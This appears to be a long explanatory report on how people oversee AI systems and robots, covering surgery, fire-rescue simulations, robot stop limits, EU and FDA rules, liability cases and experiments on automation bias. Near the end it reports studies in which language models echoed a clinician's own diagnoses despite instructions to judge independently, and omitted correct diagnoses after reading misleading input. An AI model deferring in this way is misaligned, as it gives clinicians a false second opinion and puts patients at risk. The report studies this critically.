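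The system has two parts, which communicate in plain language. Every three seconds, a planner examines recent camera images and names the next step, such as grabbing the gallbladder. It also checks whether something has gone wrong and, if so, issues a correction instead, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". A second model turns each instruction into about two seconds of movement. To teach the system to recover, the researchers put the robot into bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and recorded how a person got it out of them.

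Because the instructions are in ordinary language, a surgeon can also correct the robot by speaking to it. The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) presents this as a simple way to intervene and as a source of further training data. But in the eight tests, every correction came from the planner, so the results show that the robot can recover from its own mistakes, but they don't measure how well a surgeon could override it by voice. A spoken correction still leaves the second model to choose the exact path and force. Speech is also slow, which matters far more when an instrument is about to tear a duct than when a gripper is misaligned.

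A surgeon's corrections might still be useful, because the planner was better at detecting problems than at fixing them. It correctly judged whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, but chose the right correction from 18 options only 70% of the time. The robot could try again after a poor correction, and it eventually succeeded on all eight gallbladders. But that result is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%. The gallbladders were also outside the body, where tissue doesn't bleed or move with breathing. In a preliminary comparison, the robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon.

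By September 2026, another learned system had operated on living animals. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained it on 849 recordings of a surgeon removing the appendix from live rabbits with hand-held instruments. They tested it on four other rabbits. In three, the robot grasped and lifted the appendix and cut it off with an electrically heated instrument, without the surgeon touching the arms' controls. In the fourth, an automatic limit on the robot's joints stopped it at the handover, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

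The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and could take it back at any moment. During the operation, the surgeon mainly pressed a key to tell the robot which of four phases it was in: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut or cutting. This input mattered because the software's own guess about the phase matched the surgeon's only 25% of the time. In earlier simulations, the system reached the cutting position and closed its jaws on the tissue without a safety violation in 81% of attempts when it was given the true phase, and in 25% when it relied on a guess.

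The surgeon's power to retake control is harder to assess, because the surgeon did not use it in the three completed operations. The robot was in control for only 15 to 34 seconds in each, and its cutting instrument was live for 3 to 5 seconds. A surgeon would have had to notice and respond to a mistake within that time. Yee and colleagues also required the software to pass five checks before it could switch on the current, including a closed jaw and an interlock under the operator's control. The interlock is a more dependable form of authority than taking over, because the instrument stays off unless the operator has allowed it.

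### Supervising several robots

If a robot can work alone for a while, its supervisor can use that time to look after others. Olsen and Goodrich (2003) proposed a measure called fan-out, which is the number of similar robots one person can keep working:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work well without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working well again. If a search robot works for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of help, the operator can help four others while the first is working, so one operator can manage 60/15 + 1 = 5 robots.

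In practice, an operator who switches to a robot must first work out where it is and what it has been doing. If the robot waits 15 seconds for this each time, the interaction time rises to 30 seconds and the fan-out falls to 60/30 + 1 = 3. A display that helps the operator catch up faster could therefore be as useful as a more capable robot.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that robots need help one after another. If five robots work for an average of 60 seconds but stop at random, there is at least a 63% chance that another will stop during any 15-second interaction (1 − e^(−4 × 15/60)) and have to wait. The operator is also busy all the time, and so has no attention left for a robot that has gone wrong without stopping. For safety, neglect time should mean how long a robot can go unwatched without causing harm, which may be much shorter than how long it runs before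 it stops.

By the same formula, Waymo's ratio of 43 cars to one remote agent requires each car to drive without help for at least 42 times as long as an agent takes to handle a request. That is 21 minutes if a request takes 30 seconds.

### A robot that chooses when to ask

A supervisor's workload also depends on which decisions the robot passes on. *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) studied this in a computer simulation based on the work of the Rotterdam Fire Brigade and its firefighting robot. Each of the 72 participants supervised two robots, in separate tasks, as they searched 14 offices for victims. Some decisions were morally difficult, such as whether to send firefighters into a dangerous building to rescue someone.

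The robots scored how morally sensitive each decision was, using formulas that the researchers had derived from the ratings of 54 people. For a rescue, the formula was

sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.050 × minutes until collapse − 1.91 (if the temperature is low) − 0.48 (if the victim is near the source of the fire)

One robot handed the participant any decision that scored above 3.5, and the more autonomous robot handed over only those above 5. For example, a decision with 40 minutes left, a high temperature and a victim far from the fire scores 4.47, so the first robot would leave it to the participant and the second would make it alone. Participants could always take a decision back from either robot or hand one over.

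The less autonomous robot left 71% of decisions to people, and the other left 19%. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed any difference between the robots. Participants had the same final authority over both, but a threshold they did not choose largely determined how many decisions they made. In breast screening, the AI's risk score similarly determines how many radiologists examine a woman's images.

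The survey also indicated that people become uncomfortable with a robot deciding when the score exceeds about 4.2. Verhagen and colleagues therefore expected participants to take back decisions that scored between 4.2 and 5 from the more autonomous robot, but on average they did so only 27% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that no threshold is objectively correct, so some participants may have reasonably disagreed with this one. Still, many people evidently left decisions with the robot that others would have wanted a person to make.

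Participants whose robots described the possible good and bad consequences of each option took back more decisions than those whose robots showed how much each factor had contributed to the score. This was particularly true of sensitive decisions that the more autonomous robot had kept. Consequences probably help more because they bear directly on what to do, while a list of factors explains only the robot's score.

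Verhagen and colleagues also combined several measures, including participants' understanding of the robot and whether they intervened at the right times, into a score for meaningful human control. It averaged 51 out of 100 with the less autonomous robot and 47 with the more autonomous one, a small but statistically significant difference. The type of explanation had no significant effect on the score. The researchers conclude that people prefer to be more involved, but the evidence is mixed, because only 22 participants both noticed the difference between the robots and preferred the less autonomous one. Participants also came from the researchers' university and personal contacts, and most were under 35. Experienced firefighters might intervene more readily, or be more willing to leave routine decisions to the robot.

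### Following a robot to the exit

When a robot only gives advice, people can override it by ignoring it, but nobody did so in a well-known experiment reported in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016). A robot guided each participant to a meeting room, going to the wrong room first for half of them. The researchers then released artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. In the corridor, the robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit instead of the door the participant had come in through. All 26 participants followed it, including those who had seen it get lost a few minutes earlier.

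Participants had some reason to follow the robot. A machine that appears to be part of a building's emergency equipment may well direct people to a closer exit, and the exit it pointed to was real. But in a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most participants still did not leave by the door they knew. Some of them may have suspected that the fire was staged, and no comparison group received the same directions from a person or a sign. The experiment therefore shows that people will follow a robot that has made a mistake, but not that they trust robots more than other sources of advice.

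Related studies suggest that this behaviour depends on the situation. In computer simulations by the same research group, many people stopped using a robot guide after it had made an error. Perhaps the real smoke and loud alarm in the staged fire left people less time to think about the robot's record. In *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth and colleagues, 2017), a robot asked passers-by to let it into a locked student dormitory. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone let it in, but 16 of 21 did when it appeared to be delivering food. None of these studies repeated the staged fire, so it is uncertain how often people would follow a faulty robot in a real fire, especially now that robots are more familiar.

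### Stop buttons and automatic limits

An emergency stop button gives a person authority over a robot only if the person can press it in time. Suppose a robot arm moving at 250 millimetres per second traps a worker's hand against a table. The force on the hand rises by 75 newtons for every millimetre the arm travels, and injury begins at 150 newtons. The arm reaches that force after 2 millimetres, which takes 8 milliseconds. A person needs about 200 milliseconds to begin reacting to something they see, so even a colleague with a finger on the button would be too late.

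*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, concludes that people respond too slowly to control many contacts, collisions and losses of balance. It recommends that automatic safeguards in the robot handle these, and that people make the decisions that allow more time, such as whether to authorise a risky task or how to recover from a failure. A stop button gives little protection to an operator who cannot reach it or does not understand what the robot is doing.

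A safety-rated limit is a bound on speed, force or working area, enforced by equipment designed and tested to keep working when other parts fail. If a sensor detects that the arm is pressing too hard, the equipment brakes the arm or reduces its force without waiting for anyone to decide. The survey recommends that the AI model that plans the robot's task should be unable to override such limits. Eight thousandths of a second is little time even for a machine, so designers also reduce the danger beforehand. Halving the arm's speed near people doubles the time available and cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, while lighter arms and soft coverings reduce the force of an impact.

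These limits constrain the operator as well as the robot, because pushing the joystick harder will not produce more force. The people who set the limits have in effect made the decision in advance, when they had time to think. This fits Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view that the person responsible for a system need not be its operator. But people are tempted to weaken limits that trip too often, as Uber did when it delayed its test car's emergency response.

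Stopping can itself be dangerous. A two-legged robot may fall over if it loses power, and a robot that is lifting a patient could drop or trap them. The survey therefore recommends a response that suits the robot and its task, such as backing away slowly, putting down the load or holding still while supporting it. Pressing the button would then start one of these manoeuvres, so the operator would make the decision to stop and the software would control how the robot does it.

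Automatic limits also cannot ensure that an action is the right one. A surgical robot can cut the wrong duct without exceeding any limit on force or speed. A surgeon could prevent that mistake, but only if the robot pauses long enough before the cut for the surgeon to check.

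## What does the law ask of the person in charge, and who is blamed?

A surgeon can stop a robot from cutting the wrong duct only if the robot pauses before the cut. Regulators can make manufacturers build in such pauses, along with warnings and stop buttons, before a product goes on sale. Courts usually get involved after someone has been hurt, to decide whether the surgeon, the hospital or the manufacturer should pay. The regulators' rules and the courts' decisions may not match, so a person may be blamed for failing at a job that the rules did little to make possible.

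### Equipping the overseer in Europe

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes many medical devices and software that decides which emergency patients to treat first. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any output and stop the system "in a safe state".

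Article 14 places the duty on the provider, usually the company that makes the system, rather than on the overseer. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. It can build some of the oversight measures into the product and leave others to the deployer, such as a hospital. The compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains that, under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job. A provider that knows its sepsis tool performs poorly in some patients would therefore have to make sure doctors could learn about the weakness.

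The provision on automation bias is weaker because it requires only that people can "remain aware" of the bias. That may not be enough, since wrong AI advice misled even the doctors in Pakistan who had trained in judging it. Article 14 also gives no test of whether oversight works, such as the share of a system's errors that an overseer should catch.

Article 14's strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can exempt the police and border authorities. Article 14 has no equivalent rule for medicine. In the AI arm of MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial, one reader instead of the usual two examined most women's mammograms.

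None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists individually, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. Cars fall under separate vehicle-approval rules.

### Can the doctor check the reasoning?

In the United States, the law does not treat software as a medical device if a doctor can check how the software reached its recommendation and it meets three other criteria. The company can then sell it without authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The other criteria are that the software does not analyse images or continuous signals, that it works from ordinary medical information, and that it supports a professional's judgement without directing it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026),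 a non-binding guidance document transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the criteria.

The criterion about checking requires that the software be intended to let professionals "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it. The FDA advises developers to state which patients the software is for and what information it uses, and to describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The software should also flag anything unusual about the patient's data, such as a missing test result. In one of the FDA's examples, a program that ranks depression treatments using clinical study results fails this criterion because it neither provides the full study reports nor identifies the studies that best match the patient.

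This test measures only whether a doctor has the opportunity to review the basis for a recommendation. A doctor who has the study reports may never open them, especially if the recommendations are usually right. The FDA generally does not regulate drug-allergy alerts like the ones that prescribers in Alabama nearly always overrode. The basis for these alerts is easy to review, but that has not made doctors pay attention to them.

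Before the January 2026 guidance, software had to offer a list of options to escape the device rules, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The FDA now says it will not enforce those rules against software that gives only one recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program may recommend a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

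The old rule assumed that a list of options leaves more room for judgement, but the experiment with complex sepsis cases gives little support for this. The new rule has a different weakness, because the developer has to work out when only one option is appropriate. If the software gets this wrong, the doctor sees no alternative that might raise suspicion.

Software for urgent decisions fails the test because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review its advice, and the FDA adds that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease may be exempt from the device rules, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours is not. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is also a device. A company can still sell software that doctors cannot check case by case, but it normally has to show the FDA first that the software is safe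 and effective, as the maker of the Sepsis ImmunoScore did.

That division of labour is sensible, but its boundary is vague. The law firm Covington (2026) points out that the FDA moved its limit on time-critical uses from one criterion to another without defining "time-critical". A warning that a patient may deteriorate within two days could arguably count as time-critical or not.

### Who counts as the driver?

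UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems, so the driver remains responsible. Many countries in Europe and Asia apply UN vehicle regulations, but the United States does not. The regulation requires the car to check that its driver is paying attention and to warn a distracted driver with increasing urgency. If the driver does not respond, the car must stop itself. Manufacturers must also not mislead customers about what the system can do.

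Article 14 requires a provider to make the overseer aware of a human weakness, whereas Regulation 171 requires the machine to monitor for it. However, the machine can only measure signs of attention, and the IIHS study of Tesla drivers suggests that people can learn to produce those signs without becoming more attentive.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers cars that a regulator has authorised to drive themselves. It creates a legal role, the "user-in-charge", for a person who sits where they could take control but isn't driving. While the self-driving feature is on, the state can't prosecute the user for how the car drives, such as for speeding or running a red light. The company behind the feature answers to the regulator instead. Under an earlier law, the insurer compensates the victims of a crash and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer.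 The user remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts, and must stay fit to drive. The government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

A person who looks away from the road for ten seconds could therefore be at fault in a Level 2 car but not in an authorised one, even if the two cars steer equally well. If the authorised car asks the user to take over, however, the user becomes responsible for the driving once a set transition period ends, whether or not they have responded. How fair this rule is depends on the length of that period, because one that suits the average driver would be too short for the slowest drivers in the takeover experiments.

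### Too little blame, or too much on one person

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines could create a "responsibility gap". In his view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. The designers of a conventional machine can meet these conditions because they specify what it will do. A learning machine changes its behaviour with experience, so its designers may be unable to predict it and its operator may be unable to control it. If neither meets the conditions, nobody can fairly be blamed for harm the machine causes. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept the gap.

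Matthias's argument is strongest for a single, unforeseeable error. It is weaker for errors in general, because a hospital that installs a sepsis alert knows the alert will miss some patients, even if nobody can say which ones. The hospital can be responsible for choosing the tool and for having no other safeguard. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is partly an answer to Matthias, since it requires somebody who understands the system and can answer for it. Victims can also be compensated when nobody is morally to blame. Under the UK scheme, an insurer pays even if no person did anything wrong.

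Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. After both, much of the criticism fell on operators who had struggled with confusing automated systems. The Uber crash in Tempe fits the same pattern, since prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

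However, a person who accepts a role also accepts its duties. Uber paid its safety drivers to watch the road, and other people relied on them to do it. If supervisors could excuse every lapse by blaming boredom, the role would protect nobody. The investigators' findings also suggest that the driver could have met this duty at that moment.

That seems right but incomplete. Accepting a duty justifies blaming a person only for what they could have done, and only if they had a fair idea of what they were agreeing to. Few people know how well they will pay attention after months with a system that seldom fails, whereas a company can study this and design for it. The driver's fault also doesn't cancel the company's. Two people can each be fully to blame for the same death, even though a court that awards damages often has to divide the fault into shares that add up to 100%.

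### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury divided the blame this way in August 2025. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on had driven through a junction in Key Largo and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the parked car. The driver, George McGee, was looking for a phone he had dropped. Tesla said that McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed, and that its technology had nothing to do with the crash.

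The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla's share of that $129 million is about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million and that McGee had settled separately with the victims.

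McGee, the driver, had admitted he was wrong to be distracted. The jury evidently accepted that he had failed in a duty and that Tesla had contributed to the crash. The victims' lawyers argued, among other things, that the name Autopilot showed Tesla was willing to mislead people. The 67% is a judgement about how badly each side behaved, so it isn't comparable with a figure for causal responsibility.

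The verdict may still be overturned, at least in part. Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla's posttrial motions* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused in February 2026 to set it aside. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal court of appeals, and several organisations filed briefs supporting the company that July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which lists the appeal as pending, objects that the verdict would in effect require manufacturers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry.

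Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would be about $128 million and Tesla would owe about $170 million in total, nearly three times what the victims had offered to accept.

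### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

Courts have decided few cases about medical AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors in invented ones. Michael Bernstein, a professor of radiology at Brown University, and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in the journal *NEJM AI* in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 people took part. They read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or a lung abnormality. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used an AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong.

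In the brain bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the description did not mention AI, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and 72.9% when the AI had found it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a similar pattern for the lung case, where 78.7% sided with the patient if the AI had found the cancer.

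An AI's warning is evidence, so jurors can reasonably judge a radiologist more harshly for dismissing one. But lawsuits give jurors an unrepresentative sample of the AI's warnings. Nobody sues a radiologist for correctly dismissing a false alarm, so whenever a patient sues over a missed finding that the AI had flagged, the AI was right. A juror who doesn't know about the false alarms may conclude that the radiologist ignored a reliable system.

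Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often its "all clear" results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. Participants who knew the error rate were also less likely to rule against a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI. Jurors in a real trial would have more to consider, including expert witnesses and one another's opinions.

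A second line of research concerns treatment. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults about a physician who accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and harmed the patient. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023–24 with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 members of the German public and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whereas American courts usually leave the decision to a jury.

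Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose physician consulted the hospital's AI about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the physician either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful physicians could have made the same decision.

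| AI's recommendation | Dose the physician gave | US public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Non-standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard | Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Standard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups rated a physician who rejected standard advice as less reasonable than one who accepted it. When the advice was non-standard, accepting or rejecting it made no meaningful difference to the rating. Americans rated either dose 0.42 points higher when the AI supported it, and rated the standard dose another 0.29 points higher, so the two effects roughly cancelled out when the AI recommended a non-standard dose. German physicians rated a non-standard dose 0.76 points higher when the AI supported it, but the effect of its support on the standard dose was small enough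 that it could be due to chance.

These results contradict an earlier worry common among legal scholars that malpractice law would stop doctors from following unusual AI advice. However, every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants tended to find even the least popular decision reasonable. The researchers also excluded nearly half of the American participants, mainly for failing attention checks or not finishing. All participants read about the same patient.

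### The incentive to agree

A radiologist who knows how jurors react has a reason to go along with the AI's warnings. Suppose an AI flags 1,000 head scans in which the radiologist sees no bleed, and 20 of these patients have one. If the radiologist clears all 1,000 and those 20 patients sue, the radiologist would lose about 15 of the cases at the verdict rates in Bernstein's experiment, compared with 11 if there had been no AI. Ordering another scan for everyone would remove that risk, and the patients and insurers would bear most of the cost of the 980 unnecessary scans.

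Bernstein has warned about this kind of defensive medicine. Still, legal pressure to follow an AI's advice could improve the average decision among professionals who give it too little weight, like the radiologists and dermatologists in the earlier experiments. But the pressure depends little on whether the AI is right. It is strongest when the AI reports a problem, even if the radiologist has good reason to think the report is a false alarm.

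A radiologist can reduce the legal risk by reading a scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. In a later experiment by the same group, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Penn State reports that nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it before seeing the result and again afterwards. The lower figure is close to the 56% who sided with the patient in the first experiment when there was no AI.

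The second reading takes time, a trade-off that Bernstein acknowledged in an interview with AJMC (2026). It also changed the verdicts even though the radiologist missed the bleed both times. A hospital might therefore adopt double reading because it looks careful, but experiments on showing advice before or after a first opinion have not settled whether it makes radiologists more accurate.

### Who pays for the final say?

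A developer can use a doctor's final authority as a legal defence. In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, Bettelheim (2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Tesla similarly argued that McGee was responsible for driving, but this only partly persuaded the Florida jury.

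The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, wants to limit this defence. In October 2026 it published a framework that divides liability among physicians, developers and health systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses, which make customers cover the cost of claims against a vendor. In November the AMA called for laws to protect physicians who use an AI product as intended. It wants hospitals and other organisations to be liable if they require doctors to use a particular product and its errors cause harm.

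The AMA is defending its members' interests, but its argument is strong where the doctor had no effective authority. A triage system may misjudge a patient the doctor has not met, or a recommendation may rest on an outdated diagnosis the doctor cannot check. The argument is weaker for a doctor who had the scan on the screen and time to look at it. Complete protection from liability could also remove one reason to check, so a better rule would base liability on what the doctor could realistically have noticed. Courts may already be starting to share out responsibility. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Axios that courts around the country are finding the companies that build and deploy AI systems responsible for what those systems do.

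### Feeling responsible with few options

People who oversee machines also judge their own responsibility, and if they don't feel responsible, they may have less reason to take care. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this feeling depends on the choices an interface allows. Each of 274 participants watched ten videos from a delivery drone facing problems such as bad weather or a broken camera. After an alarm, they saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some participants, a simulated AI greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. It never removed the correct action. In the last video, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure before they rated their responsibility.

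Participants with only one option felt less responsible for the crash than the others, and felt that they had known less and contributed less to it. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants with one option did not shift responsibility to the developer, whom participants rated about the same in every condition. This resembles Matthias's responsibility gap, but only in how people felt. Participants with one option were largely right to feel less responsible, because their only alternative was to refuse the AI's choice, which would not have saved the drone either.

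Decisions were also significantly more accurate with one option than with two, four or six, but cutting six options to two brought no detectable improvement. So even with a perfectly accurate AI, the interface measurably improved safety only when it left the person nothing to decide. The participants were not professional overseers and no real drone could crash, so trained operators might make better use of a shorter list.

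Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. Participants in their study could always reject every action, but did so in less than 2% of decisions. A company could cite an option like this as proof that its overseers can disregard the system, as Article 14 of the AI Act requires. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices and argue that they should not satisfy the Act, because a person who can only accept the machine's plan or let the drone crash has no real means of preventing harm.

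## What makes a human's final say effective?

Even people who have real alternatives to an AI's plan, unlike the drone operators with only one option, may not use them when it matters. Most remedies try to make people check the advice more carefully. These remedies work only if people reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting much more of the right advice.

### Warnings about a particular case

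Telling people that an AI makes mistakes doesn't help them much, because it doesn't show which suggestions to doubt. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being warned that the system was unreliable.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a more specific warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial posted in June 2026. The 72 physicians, all trained in using AI, worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light.

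According to the trial's registration, three language models rated their confidence in each recommendation, and the average set the light's colour. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between. If the benchmark accuracy were 80%, ratings of 100%, 100% and 50% would average 83% and turn the light orange. With two ratings of 100%, the light would turn red only if the third were below 40%, so the average can hide one model's low confidence.

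Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9). That is a worthwhile gain, given that wrong advice lowered physicians' scores by 14 points in the team's earlier trial, although that trial used a different model. But the interval is wide, and this trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure.

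The overall score also doesn't show what happened when the light was wrong. Suppose doctors without a light catch half of an AI's errors. With a light, they catch 90% of the errors marked red, but relax when the light is another colour and catch only 10% of the rest. They catch more errors overall only if the light turns red for more than half of the AI's errors. False reassurance can be harmful. In the British eye-tracking study, readers found far fewer of the cancers the AI missed than when they read without AI. *Automation bias in action* recommends taking this effect into account when setting the AI's thresholds.

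Red lights on good advice are a problem too. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, and the light turns red for 80% of wrong ones and 10% of right ones, only 30% of red lights will be on wrong recommendations. Doctors may then ignore red lights, as they ignore allergy alerts. In the trial, half the recommendations were wrong, so a red light was much more likely to be correct.

The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the models to detect. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1 itself, judging recommendations that people had altered. In ordinary use it would be judging its own mistakes, which it may be more likely to accept. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes.

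### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes a person think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 members of the public. Participants looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong for a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others were given a forcing function: they had to decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it or click a button to see it.

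| Outcome | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Identified it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions helped people resist wrong advice, although people with no AI still did much better on those meals. But overall accuracy barely changed because, judging by the figures, forcing also reduced accuracy by about 5 percentage points when the AI was right (from 72% to 67%). This tradeoff might be worthwhile in medicine if following a wrong suggestion does more harm than ignoring a right one.

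Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they tended to do worse with the designs they liked and trusted more. In those cases, forcing significantly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking choose both the ingredient to replace and its replacement. Other people improved significantly only at identifying the ingredient.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues with six breast radiologists. The researchers shifted the AI's grade by one category in 30% of 200 mammograms. Radiologists followed the wrong grade in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before making their own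 assessment, and changed a correct grade to match it in 33.9% when they saw it afterward. The two measures differ slightly, because a radiologist who saw the AI's grade first might have made the same mistake alone, but they show little sign that deciding first helped.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether 70 US physicians diagnosed written cases better when they saw an analysis from a customised version of GPT-4 before or after making their own decision. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who decided first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the analysis. The difference between the final scores of 85% and 82% could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the group that saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better, by 8.9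 percentage points.

The AI scored 87% alone, and the researchers had not planted any errors, so the study was a weak test of the main benefit of deciding first, which is to protect people from bad advice. Deciding first also seems to take longer. Among physicians who followed the instructions, it took an average of 723 seconds per case, compared with 631 for seeing the AI first. Over 20 cases, that would add about half an hour. The difference was smaller and not statistically significant when the researchers included everyone.

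People who decide first may also keep their own mistakes. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice corrected fewer than half of their initial errors (35.4% to 47.2%).

Another problem is that the AI may repeat the doctor's answer if it can read it. In a sample of 58 cases from the GPT-4 trial, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had seen them and 3% of the time when it had not, even though the researchers had instructed it to analyse the case independently. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in 21 configurations of eight language models. When the models saw a clinician's reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis,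 they were 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it on average, and GPT-4o was 29.8 points less likely.

A doctor could easily mistake an AI's echo of their own view for a second opinion. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists were more willing to accept an AI's triage recommendation when it matched their own judgement. The obvious solution is for the doctor and the AI to each commit to an answer before seeing the other's. Lopez and colleagues also found that telling a model that the clinician was uncertain recovered accuracy lost to misleading input.

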